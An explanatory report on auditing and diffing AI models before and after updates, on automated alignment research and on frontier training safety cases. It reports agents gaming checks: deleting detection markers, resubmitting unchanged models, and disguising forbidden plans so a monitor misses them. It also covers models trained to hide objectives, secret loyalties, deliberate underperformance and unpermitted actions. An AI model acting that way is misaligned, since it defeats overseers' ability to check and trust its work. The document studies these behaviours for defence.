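At each layer, a model represents a token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, few of which mean anything individually. Many researchers think that models store concepts as directions, which are particular mixtures of activations, and that a model has more concepts than there are activations in the list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of these directions, called features, and expresses each list of activations as a sum of a few features.

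A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, worked as follows:

1. They gave both models the same text and collected 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers.
2. The crosscoder converted each pair into a single list of feature strengths and kept only the strongest, about 200 per token.
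3. It rebuilt each model's activations from those features, using one direction per feature for the first model and another for the second.
4. Training adjusted the dictionary until the rebuilt activations were close to the originals.
5. Software then wrote a description of each feature.

The lengths of a feature's two directions show which model uses it:

R = length in new model ÷ (length in new model + length in old model)

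A feature with a length of 3 in the new model and 1 in the old has an R of 0.75. An R near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and an R near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to the new model.

Crosscoders are poor at finding features that only one model has. Training favours features that help rebuild both models' activations, so the crosscoder tends to represent a new concept as a version of an old one. Anthropic compares this to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French word *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". An editor looking for new words would miss it. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of 0.89, so they still helped rebuild Qwen's activations.

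Jiralerspong and Bricken divided the dictionary into a shared section and a section for each model. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from the shared section and that model's own section, so a Llama-only feature has no effect on the rebuilt Qwen activations. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. The divided dictionary found more of the 102 than the ordinary one did, but it also generally produced more false positives. The researchers consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm.

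The comparison of Llama and Qwen identified a Qwen-only feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers tested its effect by changing its strength while the model generated text, a technique called steering. Suppressing the feature led Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government text. Amplifying a Llama-only feature for American exceptionalism led Llama to assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. Anthropic reports that the method rediscovered the Qwen feature in all five attempts and the Llama feature in four of five.

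These two features were among thousands of candidates. One dictionary had 131,072 features, of which 5% were exclusive to one model, so a reviewer would have at least 6,500 to consider. At one minute each, reviewing them would take more than 100 hours, and most would be harmless. A reviewer also can't tell from this method whether a developer intended a behaviour or the model learned it from its data by accident.

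### When the change is small

Llama and Qwen, which come from different companies, differ much more than the versions of a model before and after a typical update. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) found that existing crosscoders work poorly on narrow fine-tuning, which is training on a single subject or habit. They changed the crosscoder's training to prioritise directions that differ between the two versions. On ten planted-behaviour models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, they used the resulting crosscoder to find features that caused the trained behaviour. It did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders but only matched methods that use no feature dictionary.

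Some apparent differences between models come from the crosscoder itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial test in which the researchers knew which concepts the models shared. Shared and exclusive features were active at different rates when the crosscoder had 1,024 dictionary entries for 700 concepts, but this difference disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450 concepts. A reviewer who saw only the first result might have attributed the difference to the models.

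A feature can also look new because the researcher used new text, even if training did not change the model's response to that text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Bricken and colleagues dealt with this in 2024. They started with a dictionary for the old model and retrained it first on the old model's activations from the fine-tuning data, then on the updated model's activations from the old data, and finally on the updated model's activations from the fine-tuning data. Changing the text and the model separately helps show which of them altered a feature.

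### The average difference on ordinary text

A much simpler method needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both versions of a model 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each. For each position, they calculated:

average difference = mean of (new activations − old activations)

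On a single text, the difference between the two versions of the model depends largely on the text's topic. Averaging the difference over thousands of unrelated texts mostly removes the effects of topic and leaves whatever the update adds on every text.

The result is still a list of numbers, so the researchers interpreted it in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that gets the model to repeat words, and noted which words the model then gave a high probability. They also added a multiple of it to the new model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions, which exaggerated the effect of the update.

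One of the researchers' test models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, from training on lists of numbers. The likely words for this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the average difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee".

To measure how useful this information was, they gave it to an agent running GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models with planted behaviours had learned. The agent could also ask both versions of each model a limited number of questions. Another model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject of the training, and 4 or more meant that it had also found much of the detail.

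| Information given to the agent | Question limit | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did better with activation differences alone than with 50 questions alone. But even the best agent usually found only the broad subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, for example, it might identify scientific cooking instructions as the subject without finding the false claims.

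### Why these tests may be too easy

Minder and colleagues warn that their own success rate is misleading. Most planted-behaviour models are trained on examples that all share a subject, such as baking. The model can improve on this data by favouring that subject on all text, even unrelated text. They tested this explanation by replacing the relevant part of the new model's activations with the old model's. All three models they tested then did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two did better on ordinary text.

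The traces weakened substantially when the researchers added one ordinary web document to the training data for every ten about the false facts. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models could still learn false facts from the mixed data, though one of the three learned them noticeably less well. The general training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left few traces or none.

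A company's update to its main chat model usually combines many kinds of data and several goals, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did in April 2025, so it is more like the mixed training than the training on 40,000 documents about false facts. The method's 91% figure came from a narrow adapter and is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a major release.

### Changes in the scores for the next token

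A model's answers can stay the same while its logits change. Suppose a text begins "We met outside the", and the old model gives "station" a logit of 9 and "cake" a logit of 1. After an update, the logits are 9.1 and 4. The logit for "cake" has risen by 3, but the model will still almost never write it here, because "station" is about 160 times as likely.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, collect such changes from ordinary text. For each token v after each piece of text x, they calculate:

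Δ(v, x) = new logit(v, x) − old logit(v, x)

They recommend using the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context, the program picks the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most. It then counts how often it picked each token and ranks the tokens by that count:

count(v) = number of contexts in which v is among the top 100

A token that rises a little everywhere can rank first, even if neither model would ever write it in those texts, while one that rises sharply in a single odd sentence gets a count of only one. The program needs the logits of both versions and a shared vocabulary, but not their activations.

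Kocher and colleagues also tested Diff Mining on versions of a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, that had learned false facts about baking. The training data ranged from baking documents alone to a mix with twice as much ordinary text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the average activation difference, and an agent given those tokens came closer to identifying what the model had been taught. The test covered only one family of models and one subject, so it is too early to say that Diff Mining solves the problem Minder and colleagues identified.

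In many cases, mixing in ordinary text also put more pornographic words on the list of boosted tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that ordinary web text brought them back. A reviewer could easily mistake them for evidence that the update had a hidden purpose.

### Tokens as clues to planted beliefs

In a harder test, Kocher and colleagues used an open copy of a model that Marks and colleagues had made for a contest between human auditors. The model had learned 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to hide what it had learned. In one pass over ordinary web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims. The table lists some of these tokens and one that seems unrelated to the claims.

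| Boosted token | Share of contexts | Related claim about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.6% | The general subject of all 52 claims |
| Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise a certain type of variable in Kotlin code |
| chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes that contain chocolate |
| atomic | 11.5% | They like to see the atomic number after each chemical element |
| math | 8.9% | They like answers that reassure users that maths can be difficult |
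| for | 7.7% | None apparent |

The researchers could connect "chocolate" with recipes because they already had the list of claims. A reviewer without the list would know only that chocolate mattered, and would have to talk to the model about chocolate until they found a pattern. The introspection adapter that Shenoy and colleagues trained gives a reviewer more information because it describes habits in words, though it also produces false alarms.

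The results also depend on the text the reviewer chooses. One planted claim was that reward models score Spanish answers higher when they contain colour words. Colour tokens became prominent only when the researchers used multilingual text. A set of maths problems made "odds" prominent, which pointed to a claim about how to write probabilities.

When an update has several effects, the tokens from all of them end up in one list, so Kocher and colleagues tried grouping tokens whose scores tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and Python comments, one group contained mostly baking words and another mostly coding words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings in the training documents.

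Token lists work well for updates about a particular subject. They would probably work less well for the brief-answers update, because no word stands for giving shorter answers, let alone for leaving out a warning.

### Agents that question both models

The most direct comparison is to ask both versions the same questions and read the answers. A person can do this, but has to guess which questions will reveal a difference. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the task to what it calls diffing agents. Each agent has up to ten turns to write prompts, and receives up to five answers to each prompt from both models. The team tells each agent to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to specify both the difference and the conditions under which it occurs.

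The team ran 50 agents, each with a different starting prompt, on several pairs of Google's own Gemini models. The differences they reported included these:

- Gemini 3 Flash produced exactly the number of words or characters a user asked for, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed.
- When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash kept choosing male heroes and often named them Elias Thorne.
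- Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline numbers when it refused a request about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm.

The researchers checked some of these findings, and those held up. Model diffing is meant to find surprises like the one about Elias Thorne, which a standard test would be unlikely to cover.

Google DeepMind also tested the agents on cases with a known answer. When both models were the same, the agents rarely reported a difference. The team then gave one copy of a model a hidden conditional instruction, such as answering in French if the prompt had fewer than 30 words. One agent reported that the model answered in French when prompts were shorter than about 175 characters, which is close enough to count as correct.

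The agents were generally much better at finding the behaviour than its trigger. In one case, a model changed the indentation of its Python code only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent noticed the indentation but missed the connection to animals. Similarly, the extra adapters that Goel and colleagues trained could name a hidden topic but not the code that activated it. This is a serious gap because a reviewer needs to know the trigger to judge how often users will encounter the behaviour.

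The team planted subtler behaviours, such as answers about 10% longer than usual. Agents that could compare both models almost always did better than agents given the same task with only the altered model. A length change of that size is very hard to notice without something to compare it with.

### A trained assumption that nobody found

The diffing agents failed on a model that had learned its behaviour through training. Other researchers had fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, to assume that its user is a woman, for instance when the user asks what to wear to a wedding. The agents reported that the trained model gave shorter, less formatted answers and was less likely to identify itself as an AI. These differences appeared to be real, but no agent found the assumption about gender.

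Google DeepMind attributes the poor result to the test model, whose training had caused other changes that were easier to notice. This is a fair criticism of the test, but ordinary updates can also have obvious side effects. A reviewer who receives a list of true but minor differences may stop looking before finding the important one.

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tried two other methods on the same model, and both missed the assumption. Both methods compared the two versions' answers to 1,000 prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. In the first, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped similar descriptions and summarised them. In the second, a separate model read the answers, and a sparse autoencoder identified features that occurred more often in one version's answers than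 in the other's.

When the researchers investigated the failure, they found that the trained model had never expressed the assumption in its answers, so no method based only on those answers could have found it. Few of the prompts called for it.

The two methods did about equally well. Kempf and colleagues measured how often a reported difference appeared in answers to 500 new prompts, and how often it pointed to the right model when it did. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the reported tendency to give harmful advice appeared in answers to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), but it pointed to the right model every time. The first method also detected that this model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

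The two methods described the same change differently. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the language model reported more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw them. A manual check confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Neither method in this study had access to the activations of the models being compared, because the autoencoder was attached to the reader model. The study therefore does not show that reading answers is as good as looking inside a model. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a method with access to those activations might have found the assumption about gender.

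### How human auditors have done

Most of these studies used a language model as the auditor, so they can't show what a person would learn or how long it would take. The contest that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025 is more informative because the auditors were people. Four teams of researchers received the model that had learned the 52 false claims and had to find out what was wrong with it without knowing how it had been trained. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

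The three teams that found the objective had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team, which failed, could only send the model messages. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to provoke the model, and searches of the training data. This is good evidence that access matters. But there were only four teams, and the successful ones had several kinds of access at once, so the result doesn't show how much each kind contributed. The contest also didn't test before-and-after comparison by itself.

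The work was also slow. Kocher and colleagues note that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of researchers' time. They also cite a contest by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors had less success. The auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks. Two were, and the auditors classified only one model correctly.

### Good tools and poor investigators

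A tool that reveals evidence is useful only if the investigator recognises that evidence. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench* with 56 models, made by training each of 14 behaviours into a model in four ways. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a secret loyalty that appeared only in certain conversations. The investigator was an AI agent, which examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each run, it named up to ten possible behaviours and succeeded if one was right.

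The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. It easily found behaviours such as flattery, which appeared in almost every answer. The best tools raised its success rate to just over 50%. They used a second model to write varied prompts, ran them on the suspect model and gave the agent the results.

One of these tools had the suspect model write messages as if it were a user, then sent those messages back to the model. This exposed a model that praised everything when its user worked at Anthropic but behaved normally with everyone else. Because its training conversations had involved Anthropic employees, the model wrote messages in which the user claimed to be an Anthropic researcher, and it responded to those messages with excessive praise.

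Tools for inspecting the model's internals gave mixed results. The best was the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the oracle raised the agent's success rate from 0% to 88%. For other behaviours, its answers were often too vague to help.

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output, without the agent, contained enough information to identify the behaviour. It often did, but the agent did no better when it had the tool. The researchers give three reasons. Agents used a good tool only five or ten times before going back to conversation. Agents also followed false leads, since some tools made harmless models look suspicious and others returned long lists of mostly irrelevant features. Finally, agents sometimes saw the planted behaviour but dismissed it as an ordinary quirk.

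The tools that Sheshadri and colleagues describe examine one model at a time, but lists of features and tokens from before-and-after comparisons are likely to cause the same problems. People might use such output better than the agent did because they can draw on experience with similar models, or worse because they tire of reading thousands of entries.

For the brief-answers update, a reviewer could treat the results of any comparison as suspicions to test. If a diffing agent reported that the new version left warnings out of some repair instructions, the reviewer could ask both versions 300 repair questions and count the warnings. This would take an afternoon and measure that one difference, but it would not show whether the comparison had missed others.

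### Model diffing at AI companies

Companies have begun to use model diffing on their most capable models. Anthropic did so for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, according to its system card, the report on tests that a developer publishes with a new model. Jiralerspong and Bricken explain that the company used it to track the model's growing awareness during training that it might be in a test. The card also covers logit diff amplification, a method related to Diff Mining that Kocher and colleagues describe. It exaggerates the difference between the two versions' logits while the new model generates text, so that rare new behaviours appear more often. Too much exaggeration makes the text incoherent.

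Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports experiments with activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, but these tools can also be used without comparing two models. Another Anthropic system card has a section on how the later stages of training affected "transgressive actions", which is a before-and-after question. In March 2026, Anthropic said that it had not yet applied the crosscoder with dedicated sections to frontier models.

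Outside reviewers of a closed model can't compare activations because they don't have its weights, and they can compare logits only if the developer supplies them. They can still compare answers as long as the old version remains available after the update.

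## Fast code loops and slow weight loops

A cycle of an improvement loop can take minutes or most of a year, depending largely on what the loop changes. Slow loops give reviewers longer to examine each result, but the extra time may not help much, because most slow loops change weights, and a reviewer learns far less from reading weights than from reading code.

### How long one cycle takes

The table gives rough ranges. The actual times depend on the size of the model, the hardware and the amount of testing.

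| What a cycle changes | Usual length | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tool code | Minutes to hours | Diffs, test results and logs, often with a description |
| Weights of an existing model | Hours to weeks | Training data or scoring code, training logs, checkpoints or an adapter, test results |
| A new base model | Months | The same kinds of record on a much larger scale, but usually no useful weight delta |

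A base model is a large general-purpose network that a developer trains and then adapts into products. Training usually starts from new random weights, so a matrix row in the new model has no particular connection with the same row in the old one. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones would therefore be pointless, and reviewers have to compare the two models' activations or answers instead.

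Some code loops run within a single task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while fixing a software problem. A person who wanted to approve each edit would have to keep interrupting the work.

Loops that change weights can also be quick. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents retrained small models in about 30 minutes per attempt. Even at the largest scale, a developer can train an existing base model further without waiting for a new one. OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra ready to test, and had rejected it, less than a month after Astra's release. A loop's speed therefore doesn't determine whether reviewers can read its changes, although faster loops often produce more readable ones.

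### Programs in place of trained networks

Some older projects produced a readable program for a job that a trained network could also have done. One was AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), its user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program, and code that scores each attempt. Language models then propose edits, the scoring code tests them, and the system builds on the better versions.

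*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling among AlphaEvolve's uses. A scheduler assigns each job to a machine. A hypothetical rule might pick the machine that would have the best balance of processor time and memory left over. An engineer can see the purpose of this rule by reading it, since a machine with plenty of free memory but no free processor can't take another job. A neural network could make the same choice, but the engineer would have to test it on many jobs to find out how it chooses. Google DeepMind said it chose AlphaEvolve's rule over a trained network partly because the rule was easier to read and debug.

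*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months adjusting problems and scores before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. A reviewer who sees only the final program learns little about those adjustments.

Optimizers are another example. An optimizer is the rule that decides how far to move each weight during training. Researchers have trained networks to do this job, but *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) searched through programs and found a short one called Lion. For each weight `w`, it does this:

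```
c = 0.9 * m + 0.1 * g
w = w - rate * (sign(c) + decay * w)
m = 0.99 * m + 0.01 * g
```

Here `g` is the current gradient, `m` is a running average of earlier gradients, `rate` is the step size and `decay` pulls the weight towards zero. The function `sign` returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one.

An engineer can see from these lines that, apart from the decay, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, so one extreme training example can't cause an unusually large step. They also show that the optimizer stores only one extra number, `m`, for each weight. If the optimizer were a learned network instead, the engineer would have to feed it extreme gradients to see how it responded.

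Lion's code does not show how well it will train a large model. Its discoverers had to search on small tasks that differed considerably from the intended use, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) says that optimizers found this way need especially careful testing across model sizes. A model trained with Lion is also no easier to read than any other.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applied program search to the agent itself. In 2003 Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the Darwin version tests each rewrite instead. According to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the system picks an agent from an archive in each cycle and has it modify its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, so people can trace any agent's ancestry patch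 by patch.

This record exposed a case of cheating. The researchers had asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One variant improved its score by removing the markers the check used to detect such claims, and the researchers could find the removal in its code. If the agent had instead learned to avoid the check through training, the researchers would have had no deleted line to find.

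### Newer program searches

A program can also be hard to review. *OPTScientist* (2026), a successor to Lion's approach, criticises unrestricted code search for producing invalid programs that are difficult to audit. It instead searches for optimizers written in a small language in which every stored quantity and operation has a declared type. This restricts what the search can find, but reviewers have fewer kinds of operation to understand.

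A readable program can also score well for the wrong reason. *CVEvolve* (2026) describes a system that writes programs to process scientific data, and warns that such a search can fit its development data too closely unless someone sets aside other data for a final test. A reviewer may understand what each line does without realising that a threshold suits only the images used during development.

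Other successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine change more of the loop. The original could not alter its rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Hyperagents can edit the procedure that makes the modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. A reviewer of such a system has to read changes both to the agent and to how the system will change agents later.

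### Finding the cause of a fault

Suppose the brief assistant starts leaving out safety warnings after 1,000 code commits, and the developer knows that a single commit is responsible. The developer can find it by bisection, starting with a test of the version after commit 500. If that version still gives the warnings, the fault is in the last 500 commits, and otherwise it is in the first 500. Each test halves the number of commits left to search, so ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At five minutes a test, the search takes less than an hour and leaves the developer with one diff to read.

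Now suppose the fault came from one of 1,000 data files added to the training set. The developer can halve this list too, but has to train a new model for each test. The reason is that training adds the effects of all the data together. In its simplest form, with a fixed step size:

new weights − old weights = −rate × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Each g is the average gradient for one small batch of examples. Splitting 2,400 examples into batches of 16 gives 150 batches, and each can change every weight that the developer is training. The weight delta contains only the total of these changes. A version-control program can identify the commit that last changed any line of code, but nothing comparable exists for a weight.

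A developer who had saved every gradient still could not remove the effect of batch 20 by subtracting its gradient. Each gradient depends on the weights at that moment, so the remaining 130 batches would have produced different gradients without batch 20. The developer also can't recognise the faulty part of a weight delta by looking at it, because no part has a fixed meaning.

How long the search takes depends on the length of each training run. Ten runs of 30 minutes take five hours, which is practical, but ten runs of two weeks take 20 weeks. A company could shorten this to four weeks by training 31 models at once, which would divide the list into 32 parts and finish the search in two rounds. That would require 62 training runs instead of ten.

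Bisection also assumes that one change caused the fault, whereas OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on several changes combined. Ten changes, each either included or left out, give 1,024 combinations. Faults in code can also depend on combinations of changes, but a developer can usually test a combination without training anything.

The search takes more training runs when the fault depends partly on chance. Some models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code became misaligned with one random seed but not another. If the responsible data produced the fault in only half of all runs, a developer who trained four models at each step would still have about a 6% chance of missing it (0.5⁴). Ten steps would then take 40 runs.

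Testing saved checkpoints first takes less compute than retraining. If the developer has 1,000 checkpoints from a single run, ten tests can show roughly when the fault appeared. The developer can then look at the training data from that period. But the model's response to that data also depended on what it had already learned, so the developer may still need to retrain it to confirm the cause.

### How much time each change gets

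The main argument for slow loops is that they give reviewers more time. If a team has 40 reviewer-hours a week and its agents open 500 pull requests a week, reviewers can spend 4.8 minutes on each, enough for about ten lines at the pace of the students in the 2009 review study. If the team instead produces one new checkpoint a month, reviewers have about 160 hours to examine it.

In 160 hours, the reviewers can run standard tests, compare the new model with the old one and follow up anything strange before customers depend on it. For example, the blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had done, and that it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission. OpenAI cancelled the release but hopes to use the same base model for further training.

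Many agents' pull requests, by contrast, merge with no recorded human comment, and a readable diff is of no use if nobody opens it.

A monthly checkpoint usually combines many changes, so comparing 4.8 minutes with 160 hours is misleading. If agents made 2,000 edits to its data, scoring code and settings, as many as there were pull requests in four weeks, the team still has 4.8 minutes for each edit. The slower loop lets the team spend the same 160 hours on the combined result instead of on each edit.

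Reading 300 answers from the finished model is often a good use of reviewers' time if they want to know what the model will do. The answers are direct evidence of its behavior, and reviewers can't predict much from an edit to a reward signal. Reading them helps less with explaining why the model behaves as it does, because reviewers still can't separate the effects of the 2,000 edits without retraining.

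OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. Some failures may appear only after days of work. If a test takes three days, a team can run about ten rounds a month, however many copies of the model it tests in each round.

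A company doesn't always use a slow loop to give reviewers more time. David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft its preparedness framework, wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* also quotes OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

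Developers can reverse a text edit by itself. They can also reverse a weight change by restoring an old checkpoint, which brings back the old model exactly but removes every improvement made since. Rolling back a faulty model doesn't undo its effect on other models. If it wrote their training data or scored their answers, they may keep its habits, as happened with the goblin habit in OpenAI's models.

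Slow loops therefore help reviewers test changes, but help them much less in explaining what went wrong. Leaving so much code unread is a serious problem with how people run fast loops, but code is still easier to inspect than weights. A reviewer can open an unread diff a year later and find the line that caused a fault, but could study an old weight delta for a month and still need to retrain the model.

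### Automated researchers that retrain models

The study by Chen and colleagues is a useful test of these arguments because AI agents designed the training changes and the loop was fast. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours and produced roughly 150 scored methods, so each cycle took about an hour and a half of one agent's time.

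For each method, people could examine records from before, during and after training.

| Record | How software checked it |
|---|---|
| A "mini-paper" on the method, its purpose, its data and its settings | A monitor compared it with the code |
| The training code | A monitor looked for benchmark data and for training text from larger models |
| The trained weights | A separate evaluator ran safety and capability tests |
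| The log of the agent's work, including its reasoning | A monitor searched it for cheating after the run |

The agent had to write the mini-paper before training, and the system froze the text so that the agent could not revise its reasons after seeing the result. The monitor rejected the method if the code differed materially from the paper, or if the paper left out a detail that a reader would need to repeat the work. Any later edit to the code required new approval. These rules address several problems with agents' reports and research papers.

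The scoring rule made it harder to succeed by improving only one number. For each safety benchmark, the evaluator calculated:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half of the gap to 1.0. The evaluator then took the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks. Closing 60%, 60% and 0% of three gaps has the same ordinary average as closing 40% of each, but its geometric mean is zero instead of 40%. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

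Agents never saw the test questions, and another benchmark was hidden from them completely, in files that only the evaluator's user account could read. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues also tested selected methods on larger models and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the improvements mostly held. The results did not generalise when agents optimised a single benchmark.

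The monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 logs (2.4%). In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and one agent called this "a lottery" in its reasoning. Other agents imitated the format of the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan so that the monitor would miss it. One lucky resubmission was the only one of these methods to reach the top three for the failure it targeted, and Chen and colleagues excluded all of them from the reported results.

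The true rate of cheating may be higher. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the monitor that approved their code, and also confirmed the suspected cases of cheating, so the agents and their checkers may have shared some blind spots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Reading all 1,601 mini-papers at ten minutes each would take a person about 267 hours. The later mini-papers probably take longer, since another model's ratings indicate that the methods became more complex during each run. The added complexity may not have been necessary, because among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and a higher score weakened or reversed.

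In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used around 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. At one minute per example, a person could read them all in a 40-hour week. The resulting model scored 65% for alignment in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

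A reviewer of that change would know what the agent did, why it expected the data to help and how the model performed on the tests, but not which examples mattered or what else the model had learned. The audits covered only the ten chosen failures, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They expect automated work to slow down for harder failures that appear only over days of use, because each attempt would take much longer to test.

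### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines published on September 28, 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation for reviewers before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, about an activity's risks. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI says it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI.

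Two news reports give more of the contents: one by the Chinese journalist 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The main items that reviewers would examine are these:

| Subject | Evidence for reviewers |
|---|---|
| Training data and scoring | Dataset reviews by people and by software, repairs to faulty training tasks, adjustments to graders |
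| The model's behaviour | Alignment tests, and measurements of how often it recognises that it is in a test |
| Containment | Results of repeated attempts to break out of the sandbox, the closed environment where the model works |
| Monitoring | Whether the system catches known kinds of misbehaviour and staff answer its alerts in time |
| Objections | A critical report by someone from another team, and the training team's response |

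The guidelines also say that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning trace. If a grader penalised suspicious reasoning, training could teach the model to hide it, and reviewers would lose useful evidence. OpenAI wants developers to store transcripts from training, testing and internal use so that nobody can alter them. This would protect reviewers against the kind of faked record that METR found with OpenAI's agents.

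Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and each could stop the run. Training would pause automatically if staff did not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. These rules let the documents affect whether training continues, but they don't make 2,000 combined edits easier to understand.

After a serious incident, the guidelines call for experiments to find the cause. Researchers might remove a suspected part of the training and repeat the run (an ablation), or draw new samples to study how the behaviour developed. These expensive tests make a trained fault slow to trace. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), developers should also be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or scoring answers. With such a record, OpenAI might have found much sooner where its goblins had spread.

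OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, and the company was still implementing them when it published them. thezvi considers the guidelines a good start but doubts that even full compliance would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants companies to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment scores, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to do well on the tests behind those scores. A safety case can organise the scores without resolving this doubt.

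By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says the new requirements slow releases.

Some outside reviewers are also getting access. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, these reviewers can receive checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documents, and speak to the researchers responsible, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will also see records of interventions during training. One of the claims it will assess is that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

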